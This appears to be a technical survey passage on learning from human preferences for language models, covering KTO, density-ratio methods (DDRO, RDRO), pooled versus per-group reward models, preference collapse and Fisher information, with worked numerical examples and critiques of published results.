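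The first condition requires the estimated probabilities that A beats B and that B beats A to add up to one. Shi, Liu and colleagues point out that several published preference models don't ensure this. Suppose A, B and C form a symmetric cycle and all three beat D. A faulty model gives each winner in the cycle 0.6 and each loser 0.2, and correctly gives D 0.45 against each of the others. Against an even mixture of A, B and C, any member of the cycle scores (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.2)/3 = 0.43, and D scores 0.45. Always playing D is then an equilibrium strategy for the first player, even though D loses to each of the others. Showing the model each pair in both orders and averaging the two estimates restores the condition but doubles the number of model calls.

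Even in a well-behaved game that allows mixed strategies, the equilibrium can ignore a minority's preference. If 60% of people prefer one of two responses, the equilibrium without a KL penalty gives that response every time, whereas a policy that reflected the split would give it 60% of the time. Shi, Liu and colleagues prove more generally that no smooth payoff learnable from pairwise preferences can guarantee a unique equilibrium equal to such a target policy, even when Bradley-Terry holds. The equilibrium can also leave out part of a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues give an example of four responses in a cycle where the equilibrium plays three equally often and never plays the fourth.

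## Learning from separate sets of good and bad responses

Most of the methods so far need two responses to the same prompt. Many products collect simpler feedback, where a user reads one answer and clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These labels accumulate as people use the product. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *KTO* that such labels are more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect than comparisons.

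### What a single label measures

Suppose the reference policy writes the responses, and users mark response y good with probability s(y). Let t be the share of all responses to the prompt that they mark good. The good and bad responses then have the distributions

p₊(y) = π_ref(y) s(y)/t and p₋(y) = π_ref(y)(1 − s(y))/(1 − t).

In the running example, let the log-odds that users mark a response good equal its reward minus 1. Then t = 0.431.

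| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Marked good | p₊ | p₋ | p₊/p₋ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.2 | 0.731 | 0.339 | 0.094 | 3.59 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.348 | 0.263 | 1.32 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.269 | 0.312 | 0.642 | 0.49 |

The last column is a density ratio, which measures how much more common a response is among the good ones than among the bad. It equals the odds of a thumbs-up times the factor (1 − t)/t, which is the same for every response to the prompt. Its logarithm therefore falls by 1 from A to B and from B to C, just as the reward does.

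Two-stage RLHF doesn't strictly need pairs either, because a developer could fit a reward model to these labels by logistic regression and then run reinforcement learning as usual. The methods below skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the labels.

### Kahneman-Tversky optimisation

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) bases its loss function on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. The theory holds that people value an outcome by its distance from a reference point, that each further gain or loss matters less than the last, and that losses matter more than equal gains. In experiments with monetary gambles, the median person weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains.

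In KTO, the "outcome" is u(y) = log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and the reference point z₀ is KL(π ‖ π_ref), the average of u over the policy's own responses. The loss for one response is

- λ_D [1 − σ(β(u(y) − z₀))] if it is good, and
- λ_U [1 − σ(β(z₀ − u(y)))] if it is bad.

Sampling from the policy to compute z₀ would be slow, so KTO estimates it from the training batch. It matches each prompt with the response to another prompt, averages u over these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. Training treats this estimate as a constant.

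The weights λ_D and λ_U can represent loss aversion, but standard KTO has none because both equal 1 by default. Developers use the weights mainly to correct for unequal numbers of good and bad responses. For data with one good response for every ten bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend λ_U = 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. The link to psychology is also loose because users never see u, and experiments with gambles don't show that people value answers by u.

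The S-shaped curve makes the gradient proportional to σ(1 − σ), which is 0.25 at the reference point but only 0.007 when β(u − z₀) is 5 or −5. Responses that the model fits very badly or very well therefore have almost no effect on KTO training. This helps when the badly fitted responses are mislabeled, but the model may never learn from those that are labeled correctly, a risk that Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge.

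### What KTO converges to

Hold z₀ fixed, set both weights to 1, and write σ for σ(β(u − z₀)). The average loss on a response that users mark good with probability s is

s(1 − σ) + (1 − s)σ = s + (1 − 2s)σ.

This falls as u rises if s is above one half, however narrow the majority, and falls as u falls if s is below one half. In the running example, s is above one half for A, exactly one half for B and below one half for C, so a flexible policy minimises the loss by always answering A, whatever the value of β. As with DPO on one-sided comparisons, the policy stays near the reference only because the gradient shrinks or training stops.

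*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) reaches a similar reading without psychology, describing KTO as an estimator of the total variation distance between good and bad responses. The best classifier for this distance depends only on which of the two groups a response is more common in, not on how much more common it is. Binary classifier optimisation (BCO) corresponds instead to the Jensen-Shannon divergence and uses a logistic loss. With unlimited data and a suitable offset, minimising that loss makes the implicit reward equal to log(p₊/p₋). In the running example, the resulting policy at β = 1 is the same as that of two-stage RLHF.

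Ethayarajh and colleagues also argue that KTO handles contradictory labels better than DPO. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response a to response b, but the reference policy makes b twice as likely as a. At β = 1, DPO's optimal policy still produces b 57% of the time, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that a KTO update raises the probability of a relative to b. DPO also does this in the example, raising the probability of a from 33% to 43%. The KL penalty prevents a larger increase, as it would in two-stage RLHF.

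Their experiments give better evidence for KTO. They split comparison data into single responses, treating each winner as good and each loser as bad. When they trained a version of Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, its accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 39.0% to 53.5% with KTO and to 40.0% with DPO. KTO still reached 50.0% with only one response from each pair. KTO also beat DPO on Llama 7B, even after they discarded 90% of the good responses. They found no significant difference between the two methods on the smaller Pythia models.

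Replacing the S-shaped curve with a logarithmic one like DPO's lowered the mathematics score to 42.5%, while removing the reference point z₀ lowered it to 49.5%, so the shape of the loss seems to matter more than the reference point. A cruder method with fixed rewards of +1 and −1 also matched DPO on all but the largest of seven models, which suggests that a binary signal can contain most of the useful information in these datasets.

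### Direct density ratio optimisation

Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, start from a different target. Their method, DDRO, tries to make the policy equal to p₊, the distribution of good responses. It takes one sample of good responses and another of bad ones, and assumes that the reference policy is a mixture of the two distributions:

π_ref = t p₊ + (1 − t) p₋.

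This holds if the reference policy wrote the responses. DDRO also assumes that t is the same for every prompt. Dividing by p₊ and rearranging gives the ratio of bad to good,

p₋/p₊ = (π_ref/p₊ − t)/(1 − t).

The policy under training, π, then takes the place of the unknown p₊ on the right. Call the result g. DDRO chooses π so that g separates the two samples as well as possible, by minimising the logistic loss

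average of log(1 + g) over good responses + average of log(1 + 1/g) over bad responses.

With unlimited data, the loss is lowest when g = p₋/p₊, the ratio of the bad-response distribution to the good-response distribution. This requires π = p₊, meaning that the model's distribution matches that of the good responses. The proof requires no assumption about how people compare responses, so this target exists even when preferences are cyclic. Logistic loss belongs to a family of losses based on Bregman divergences that all have this minimum.

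When t = ½, the loss simplifies, up to a constant, to −log π(y) on good responses and −log(2π_ref(y) − π(y)) on bad ones. The first term is the ordinary imitation loss, so fine-tuning on the good responses alone would also converge to p₊, without any assumption about the bad responses or the reference policy. DDRO's second term also uses the bad responses, which could make the estimate more precise if the mixture assumption holds. Higuchi and Suzuki compare DDRO with DPO, KTO and BCO, but not with fine-tuning on the good responses alone.

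### Why the target is not the best policy

Consistency for p₊ doesn't mean convergence to the policy with the highest reward. With unlimited data, the methods give these policies in the running example:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage RLHF, β = 1 | 0.529 | 0.292 | 0.179 |
| Two-stage RLHF, β = 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| KTO, equal weights | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DDRO | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.312 |

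A is the best response, but DDRO gives B slightly more often because the reference policy did. C keeps nearly a third of the probability, although users mark it good only 27% of the time. This happens because DDRO's target, p₊, is the RLHF policy for a reward of log s(y) at β = 1, and it has no setting that would sharpen it. If users approve of every competent answer, p₊ does not favour the excellent ones.

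A developer who wants the best answers could repeat the process, collecting new labels on the new policy's responses each time. After three perfect rounds, the probabilities would be 0.62, 0.30 and 0.08. But each round requires paying for new labels and adds estimation error.

### Why the ratio is unstable

Suppose a response has a probability of 0.6 among good responses and 0.001 among bad ones. The ratio of good to bad is 600. If the second probability were 0.0001, the ratio would be 6,000. A sample of 1,000 bad responses would contain about one copy of the response in the first case and probably none in the second, so the two cases are hard to tell apart from the data even though their ratios differ by a factor of ten. DDRO's ratio of bad to good likewise becomes very large for responses that are common among the bad and rare among the good.

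The training loss has a related fault. Let w = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). When t = ½, the loss on a bad response contains −log(2 − w), whose gradient with respect to log w is w/(2 − w). The gradient is 1 at w = 1, 19 at w = 1.9 and 199 at w = 1.99, so a single bad response can dominate a batch. Above w = 2, the formula gives the response a negative probability under the distribution of bad responses, so the loss is undefined.

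Higuchi and Suzuki saw such spikes in training and suppressed them by passing each response's loss through the function log σ. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, point out that the consistency proof no longer covers the modified loss. The distortion is large. If DDRO could fit each ratio separately and the true ratio of bad to good were ρ, the modified loss would be lowest at

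(2ρ − 1)/(2 − ρ)

for ρ between ½ and 2. A ratio of 0.75 would become 0.4. For ρ below ½ the fitted ratio would go to zero, and for ρ above 2 it would go to infinity. The version of DDRO that developers can actually train therefore exaggerates the differences between responses.

### The relative density ratio

Takahashi and colleagues replace the denominator with a mixture of good and bad responses. Their method, relative density ratio optimisation (RDRO), estimates

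p₊/(t p₊ + (1 − t) p₋),

which can never exceed 1/t. With an equal mixture, the response with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.001 has a relative ratio of 0.6/0.3005, or 1.997. Lowering the second probability to 0.0001 changes this only to 1.9997.

Under DDRO's mixture assumption, the denominator is the reference policy, so the policy's own estimate of the relative ratio is simply w. RDRO trains w to separate good responses from reference responses, and uses the mixture formula to avoid sampling any of the latter. The loss is

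- (1 + t) log(1 + w) − log w on good responses, and
- (1 − t) log(1 + w) on bad responses.

The gradient of RDRO's loss with respect to log w lies between −1 and t on a good response and between 0 and 1 − t on a bad one. At t = ½ and w = 1.9, the gradient on a bad response is 0.33, compared with 19 under DDRO's original loss. Training on a good response raises its probability only until w = 1/t, so a larger t keeps the policy closer to the reference. With unlimited data, the loss is minimized at π = p₊, as with DDRO.

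Both methods have a bound on the average squared difference between π(y) and p₊(y) over good responses. If the policy class contains p₊, both bounds shrink as 1/√n when each sample has n responses. DDRO's bound also contains a factor of 1/m², where m is the probability of the rarest good response. For a language model, m could easily be e^(−100), which makes the bound useless. Takahashi and colleagues replace this factor with one of order 1/t.

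That improvement may be smaller than it looks. The proof bounds how fast the loss changes with the ratio w, then applies this bound to a measure of how much the policies' probabilities can vary. Since w is a probability divided by π_ref, this step appears to need an additional factor as large as 1/π_ref, which is also enormous for long responses. The consistency result would still hold with this factor, but much of the claimed advantage over DDRO would be lost.

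For long responses, a small error by this measure is also almost no evidence that the policy is good. If every good response has a probability below e^(−50), a policy that never produces any of them still has an average squared error below e^(−100).

### Experiments with unpaired methods

Takahashi and colleagues trained four instruction-tuned models on UF-G, a dataset with 6,088 good and 9,644 bad responses from UltraFeedback and only one response per prompt. They measured win rates on AlpacaEval against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for response length and averaged over three runs:

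| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3 3B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 5.2% | 7.9% | 9.9% | 9.3% |
| DDRO | 5.4% | 7.9% | 12.1% | 15.7% |
| RDRO | 5.6% | 8.9% | 12.6% | 17.3% |

RDRO's lead was statistically significant on both Llama models. DDRO moved further from the reference policy on both good and bad responses, as expected from its distorted loss. On a second dataset, which had a good and a bad response for every prompt, RDRO and DDRO performed about equally well. DPO, trained on the same responses in pairs, did better than RDRO on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model (12.4% against 8.8%) but worse on the Llama model of similar size (10.1% against 12.7%).

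Higuchi and Suzuki had found nearly the opposite ranking for KTO on UF-G. They trained Pythia models and the original LLaMA 7B, and KTO beat DDRO on AlpacaEval by 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points at every size, a lead they describe as slight. DDRO usually did better on the other benchmarks, notably TruthfulQA.

Different learning rates may explain part of the reversal. Higuchi and Suzuki trained KTO at 5 × 10⁻⁶, the rate its developers recommend for a model with 8 billion parameters. Takahashi and colleagues used a tenth of that rate for every method. The base models and the judges also differed, so it is still unclear how KTO compares with the density-ratio methods.

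In a separate test on split pairs, DDRO beat DPO on AlpacaEval by 4.1 to 8.2 points. But UltraFeedback's responses came from other models, which breaks the assumption that the reference policy is a mixture of the good and bad distributions. The results therefore show that the losses can work in practice, but they don't test the consistency theorems. None of these experiments trains a reward model on the same single labels and then runs reinforcement learning, which would be a more direct comparison with two-stage RLHF.

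### When a Bradley-Terry fit estimates a density ratio

A developer who has good and bad responses to the same prompt can also match them at random and treat each match as a comparison. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the Bradley-Terry model then holds exactly. If a match contains y and y′, the probability that y is the good one is

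p₊(y) p₋(y′) / [p₊(y) p₋(y′) + p₊(y′) p₋(y)].

Dividing the top and bottom by p₊(y) p₋(y′) turns this into

σ( log[p₊(y)/p₋(y)] − log[p₊(y′)/p₋(y′)] ).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with log(p₊/p₋) as the reward. It requires only that, given the prompt, the good and bad responses are drawn independently from p₊ and p₋. In the running example, the fitted rewards differ by 1, so DPO on randomly matched pairs would return the RLHF policy at β = 1.

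The reward measures whatever distinguishes the good set from the bad set. If the good responses come from a strong model and the bad ones from a weak model, it measures how much more typical a response is of the strong model than of the weak one, including in style.

Ordinary comparisons usually lack this independence, because annotators choose the winner by comparing it with the loser. When their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, fitting that model still recovers the true reward differences, but these no longer equal the differences in log density ratio between winners and losers. For pairs drawn from the reference policy in the running example, the log density ratio falls by only 0.87 from A to B and 0.88 from B to C, while the reward falls by 1 at each step. Splitting comparisons into separate sets of winners and losers, as in the tests of KTO and DDRO, therefore changes the quantity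 that a method estimates. Pukdee and colleagues show that whenever Bradley-Terry holds, some pair of independent distributions would produce the same preferences, but these need not be the distributions of winners and losers in the data.

A common practice is to create a good response by editing a bad one, for instance by correcting a single error. This can cause problems because the two responses are then strongly dependent, and the Bradley-Terry model may not hold. If it doesn't, the fit converges only to the closest Bradley-Terry approximation on the pairs in the dataset. In a simulation with 16 possible responses and 131,072 comparisons, the fitted preference probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points when the Bradley-Terry model was false and 2.8 points when it was true.

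## Preferences that differ between people

All the methods so far pool labels from many people. When those people want different things, a reward model fitted to the pooled labels still gives each response a single score, which may not describe anyone's preferences. More labels of the same kind won't fix this, because they only make the estimate of that score more precise.

### What a pooled reward model estimates

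Take two responses, A and B. For 70% of people, A's reward is 1 higher than B's. For the other 30%, B's reward is 3 higher than A's. Each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model with their own rewards. The average difference in reward is

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2,

so B is better on average. But A wins a share of the pooled comparisons equal to

0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−3) = 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 0.526.

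A reward model fitted to these labels gives A a higher reward by log(0.526/0.474), or 0.10. With a small β and a reference policy that gives both answers equal probability, models trained with RLHF or DPO then answer A nearly every time. The two calculations give different results because the logistic curve flattens out. The minority's preference is three times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the probability of a choice only about twice as far from one half (0.453 against 0.231).

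*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was. It proves that, whatever the hidden context, a flexible reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons of uniformly random pairs ranks responses by average win rate, as it did with the ten annotators. Fitting one reward model to people who disagree therefore ranks responses by what voting theorists call the Borda count, an election rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks a rival below them.

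The Borda order matches the order of average rewards if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response. The example breaks this condition because the people furthest from the average all lean towards B.

In general, comparisons can't reveal the average reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for people who always choose the response they prefer, so that the labels don't record how strong a preference is. If 70% of people favour A by 1 and the rest favour B, A wins 70% of comparisons whether the minority favours B by 3 or by 2, but the average reward favours B in the first case and A in the second. They give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training removes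 information that matters a great deal to a few. They acknowledge that weighting preferences by strength can let a small group with extreme preferences determine the result.

When annotators' rankings are combined like votes, annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose three annotators rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. A's average win rate against the other two responses is 0.8, and B's is 0.7. If the two who favour B claim to prefer C to A, A's rate falls to 0.6 and B comes first, even though all five annotators actually rank C last.

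### Disagreement in PRISM

PRISM, the source of the first section's question about the South African president, records who gave each rating. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and had them talk to 21 language models in late 2023. Participants first described themselves and said what they wanted from a model, then held up to six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values and two on something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses.

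Participants largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed about whether a model should reflect their own values, which received an average rating of 54 with a standard deviation of 26.

The ranking of models depended on whose ratings Kirk and colleagues counted. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, a small Llama model fell seven in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Rankings also varied by type of conversation. The open model Zephyr 7B did well in conversations on controversial topics and poorly in unguided ones. Some of these shifts will be due to chance, because even random samples of 100 people produced noisy rankings. But ratings also differed between people who had asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists.

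In the sample chosen to represent the US population, participants picked the most popular model 45% of the time when it appeared with three others. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. The figure alone is weaker evidence for this than it seems. It is above the 25% expected by chance, and people with identical tastes would still pick different models on different prompts, because no model always writes the best answer.

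The study also simulated letting a small panel choose one model for everybody. Panels of 100 white Americans appeared to choose better for the overall population than representative panels of the same size, yet left non-white participants worse off, which the population average would not show.

PRISM has its own limitations. All participants spoke English and worked through an online platform, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people. The models were also instructed to limit answers to 50 words.

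### Three ways to model the differences

The simplest extension keeps one reward function and gives each annotator j a reliability parameter, c_j. The probability that the annotator prefers y to y' becomes

σ( c_j [r(x, y) − r(x, y')] ).

An annotator with c_j = 0 guesses, while one with a large c_j nearly always chooses the response with the higher reward. Mistakes are rarer when the rewards differ more, whereas random label flips occur at a constant rate. Only the product of c_j and the reward difference affects the labels, so the developer has to fix the scale, for instance by setting the average c_j to 1. Liu and colleagues describe versions in which reliability varies with the annotator's background or with the type of prompt, since someone may judge code well and medical advice badly.

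Reliability is a poor description of people who want different things. In the example, the model fits the labels perfectly with a reward difference of 1 in favour of A and reliabilities of 1 for the majority and −3 for the minority. The negative value describes the minority as people who can tell which response is better and consistently choose the other. If the developer rules out negative values, the best fit for the minority is zero, and their labels on this pair no longer affect the estimated reward.

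A mixture model instead assumes K groups, each with its own reward function r_k and its own share w_k of the population. If a person compares several pairs, the likelihood of all their labels together is

Σ_k w_k Π_i σ( r_k(x_i, y_w,i) − r_k(x_i, y_l,i) ).

Developers usually fit it with the expectation-maximisation algorithm. They start with a guess at each group's rewards, calculate the probability that each person belongs to each group, refit the rewards with those probabilities as weights, and repeat the last two steps. With the true values from the example, a person who chooses B once has a 60% chance of belonging to the minority, and a person who chooses B three times out of three has a 95% chance. Raheja and Pochhi mention a version of DPO that works this way, with groups of annotators in place of one pooled population.

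Groups are still crude if preferences vary continuously. Liu and colleagues describe a personalised model due to Lee and colleagues, in which

r(x, y; v) = v·Θφ(x, y),

where v is a list of facts about the person, φ(x, y) is the feature vector from the language model, and Θ is a matrix of weights. With 50 facts and 4,096 features, Θ has 204,800 entries, too many to learn from most preference datasets. Restricting it to rank 5 leaves about 20,700 free numbers. It also means that everyone's reward is a weighted sum of the same five reward functions, with weights that depend on v. The model can score responses for a new user who has never labelled anything. But two people with the same v get the same rewards, so the pooling problem returns among people who look alike on paper.

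When nobody recorded who gave each label, a developer can at least look for signs of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues' own method, distributional preference learning, replaces each response's score with a distribution of scores. In one version the distribution is normal with mean m and variance s², and the probability that A beats B is

Φ( (m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large variance marks a response on which hidden context matters.

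They tested it on HH-RLHF, where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The response itself explained 0.89 of the variation in scores on the helpfulness labels and 0.77 on the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 on the two combined. They then tried prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined labels scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. A distributional model that represents scores as a set of categories did so 32.1% of the time when they compared responses by average score, but 13.4% when they used the first percentile of each response's score distribution. On ordinary prompts, the first-percentile method scored the more helpful response higher 66.2% of the time, against 68.2% for the ordinary reward model.

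The gain therefore came from avoiding responses whose scores varied widely. That makes sense when the dispute is between helpfulness and safety, but on a question of taste or politics the same rule would favour bland answers.

### What the labels can identify

The models above differ in the data they need. If each person makes only one comparison, the labels on a pair give only the share of people who chose A. A share of 0.526 is equally consistent with the two groups in the example and with a population in which everyone favours A by 0.10.

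Asking each person twice separates these cases, provided that they don't remember their first answer. In the divided population, 70% of people would give the same answer both times, compared with 50% if everyone had the same weak preference. Two labels per person still don't determine the groups, because there are three unknowns, the size of the minority and each group's probability of choosing A. With three labels per person, the shares of people who choose A zero, one, two or three times give enough equations to solve for all three.

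Preferences among several responses raise a further difficulty. Consider two populations.

- In the first, half the people rank the responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A.
- In the second, half rank them A, C, B and half rank them B, C, A.

Every pair splits evenly in both populations, so single comparisons can't distinguish the two. But everyone's second choice is B in the first population and C in the second, which matters to a developer looking for a compromise. A single ranking of all three responses reveals the difference. Raheja and Pochhi credit Qin and colleagues with a more general result, that pairwise comparisons don't identify hidden types of annotator and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three responses.

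The result does not rule out pairwise data if the dataset records which comparisons came from the same person. One person's three comparisons among A, B and C then contain the same information as a ranking. InstructGPT's rankings contained this information before OpenAI split them into pairs.

Strong assumptions can also make up for missing data. Suppose exaggerating the contrast between A and B multiplied everyone's reward difference by t. The share choosing A would then be 0.7σ(t) + 0.3σ(−3t), which falls below one half for small t and approaches 0.7 as t grows. No single Bradley-Terry population produces that curve, so even one label per person would be enough to detect the groups, but the conclusion would depend on the assumed formula as much as on the labels.

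### Average, worst-off and personal rewards

A developer who can estimate each group's rewards still has to choose what to maximise. Liu and colleagues regard this choice as the central statistical challenge. The example gives the following results when β is close to zero and each group's reward for its less preferred response is set to zero.

| Target | Policy | Reward for the 70% | Reward for the 30% | Average |
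|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled comparisons | Always A | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Average reward | Always B | 0 | 3 | 0.90 |
| Worst-off group | A 75% of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Personal reward | A for the 70%, B for the 30% | 1 | 3 | 1.60 |

Using average reward as the target requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences. The Bradley-Terry model expresses each person's rewards in units of the random noise in that person's own choices. The minority's difference of 3 could therefore mean that they care three times as much as the majority, or that they care equally and answer more consistently. In the second case, the average would favour A by 0.4. Numerical ratings can avoid this problem, since ordinary regression on ratings converges to the average rating. However, people use sliders differently, and Kirk and colleagues accept that their ratings are less comparable between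 people than rankings are.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, aim to help the worst-off group. They first prove that a single reward function must misrepresent a sufficiently diverse population. In the example, the groups' reward differences are 1 and −3, so any single number is wrong by at least 2 for one of them. Their method fits a reward model for each group and then chooses the policy that maximises

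min over k of E[r_k(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

They tested it on GPT-2, with sentiment and conciseness as the competing goals, and on the 7-billion-parameter version of Tülu 2.

This objective depends on the level of each group's rewards, which comparisons don't identify. Adding 100 to all of the minority's rewards would make the majority worst off under every policy, so the best policy would always answer A. A developer could instead measure each group's gain over the reference policy. If that policy gives A and B equally often, any change makes one of the groups worse off, so the reference policy is already the best. The table's 75% therefore depends on where the developer sets the zero point of each group's rewards, and no labels can justify that choice.

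The objective also ignores group size, so the policy in the table would be the same if the minority were 1% of the population. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way to combine policies already trained for different preferences, says that MaxMin-RLHF has notable practical limitations. It says the same of methods that maximise a weighted sum of several rewards, with weights the developer chooses.

Personal reward avoids the conflict by giving people different answers, and it does best in every column of the table, but it needs the most data. PRISM contains about 46 rated responses per participant, far too few to fit thousands of weights separately for each person, so personalised models have to share structure between people. Personal reward also can't help when everyone must receive the same answer, as with a public notice. Kirk and colleagues add that people's preferences may conflict with their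 own interests or other people's, and a policy fitted to one person's ratings would follow those preferences too.

### Preference collapse

Another possible aim is to give each response as often as people would choose it. If 70% of labels favour coffee over tea as a suggested drink, a model that suggests coffee 99% of the time is giving a false picture of opinion. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call a policy "preference matching" if

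π(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Σ exp(r(x, y')),

with the sum running over all possible responses y'. For any two responses, the ratio of the policy's probabilities then equals the odds that annotators prefer one to the other.

Standard RLHF doesn't produce this policy even with a perfect reward model. Its solution weights each response by the reference probability times exp(r/β), so the two policies match only if β = 1 and the reference policy makes all responses equally likely. In the running example, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, the policies are as follows.

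| Response | Preference matching | Two-stage RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.665 | 0.529 |
| B | 0.245 | 0.292 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.179 |

Annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time. When the RLHF policy gives one of the two, it gives A only 64% of the time, because the reference policy was more likely to give B.

The distortion becomes severe when the reference policy strongly favours one response. If it makes one response 99 times as likely as another, and 70% of labels favour the second, RLHF at β = 1 still gives the first response 97.7% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse and describe it as ignoring minority views, although in this example the policy nearly ignores the majority. Lowering β enough reverses the result, but as β keeps falling, the policy collapses onto the response with the highest reward, even if people prefer it by only 51% to 49%. Raheja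 and Pochhi use "preference collapse" for this second case, which can also occur at a Nash equilibrium without a penalty.

When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from language models, the reference policy usually put nearly all of the pair's probability on one response, while the reward model's preference probability was often close to one half. They suspect that differences in length cause the reference policy's imbalance. If each token has a typical probability of e^(−1), a response ten tokens longer is about 22,000 times less likely. They also show that replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence, such as the χ²-divergence, doesn't remove the bias.

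### The preference-matching penalty

Xiao and colleagues look for a penalty R(π) that depends only on a response's probability and makes the matching policy optimal. For each response, the first-order condition for maximising Σ π(r + R(π)) is

r + R(π) + π R'(π) = constant.

At the matching policy, r equals log π plus a constant. Substituting this gives (πR)' = −log π + constant, and integrating gives

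R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The last two terms add the same amount to the objective for every policy, so they don't affect which policy is best. The method therefore maximises E[r(x, y) − log π(y|x)], the expected reward plus the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. The entropy term has a fixed weight of 1, whereas β in standard RLHF can be adjusted.

This removes the reference policy, which is the main thing keeping the model's text readable. Meaningless strings vastly outnumber sensible ones, so even a tiny probability on each adds up. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta, this way, its perplexity exceeded 2,300, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens of a text are, on average, under a model.

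Their working version uses the new penalty only on responses whose reference probability is at least α, and the ordinary KL penalty on the rest. They prove that the policy still matches preferences among the responses above the threshold. In the experiments, α ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. At most three whole responses to a prompt can have a probability of 0.3 or more, so the training presumably applied the threshold to individual tokens. The theorem is about whole responses and doesn't directly cover that case.

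They measured the effect by sampling pairs of responses and calculating the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities and the reward model's preferences. A divergence of zero means a perfect match. They report the largest improvements for the two models below.

| Model | Standard RLHF | Preference matching |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.16 | 0.68 |

These are reductions of about 29% and 41%. At β = 0.1, the best result for Llama 2 was a 13% reduction, from 1.53 to 1.33. The remaining mismatch is large, since a policy that put all of its probability on one response would score only 0.69 if the reward model were evenly split on every pair.

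As Llama 2 improved, its average response length rose from 108 tokens to 254 and its perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64. Measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, even though the method is meant to spread probability more widely. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold concentrates the policy on responses that were already likely.

The measurements compare the policy with a reward model, so they don't show that the policy reflects people's views more accurately. For the 70% and 30% in this section's first example, a policy that matched the reward model perfectly would answer A 52.6% of the time, which is the share of labels A wins rather than the share of people who favour it.

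Matching the probabilities of individual texts also doesn't ensure that the model expresses each opinion as often as people hold it. If the model has 10 ways to suggest coffee and 100 ways to suggest tea, and 70% of labels favour coffee over tea whatever the wording, the matching policy suggests coffee only 19% of the time. On questions of fact, the matching policy would repeat a popular mistake as often as people favour it. Xiao and colleagues limit their goal to prompts without a single correct answer, so a developer would first need to decide which prompts those are.

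## Choosing comparisons and measuring uncertainty

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and some comparisons provide much more information about the reward than others. The Fisher information helps a developer decide both which comparisons to have labeled and how much to trust the resulting estimates.

### The information in one comparison

Take the linear reward model r(x, y) = η·φ(x, y), and let Δφ = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y') be the difference between two responses' features. An annotator prefers y with probability p = σ(η·Δφ). If the label I is 1 when y wins and 0 when it loses, the log-likelihood of the comparison is

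I log p + (1 − I) log(1 − p).

Its first derivative with respect to η is (I − p)Δφ. Its second derivative is −p(1 − p)ΔφΔφᵀ, where ΔφΔφᵀ is the matrix of products of the entries of Δφ. Reversing the sign gives the Fisher information,

p(1 − p) ΔφΔφᵀ,

which measures how sharply the likelihood peaks. Information from independent comparisons adds up. If H is the total, the covariance matrix of the estimated weights is approximately H⁻¹ in large samples.

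The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when annotators split evenly and 0.0475 when they choose one response 95% of the time. For the same feature difference, the evenly split comparison carries 5.3 times as much information because its label is harder to predict.

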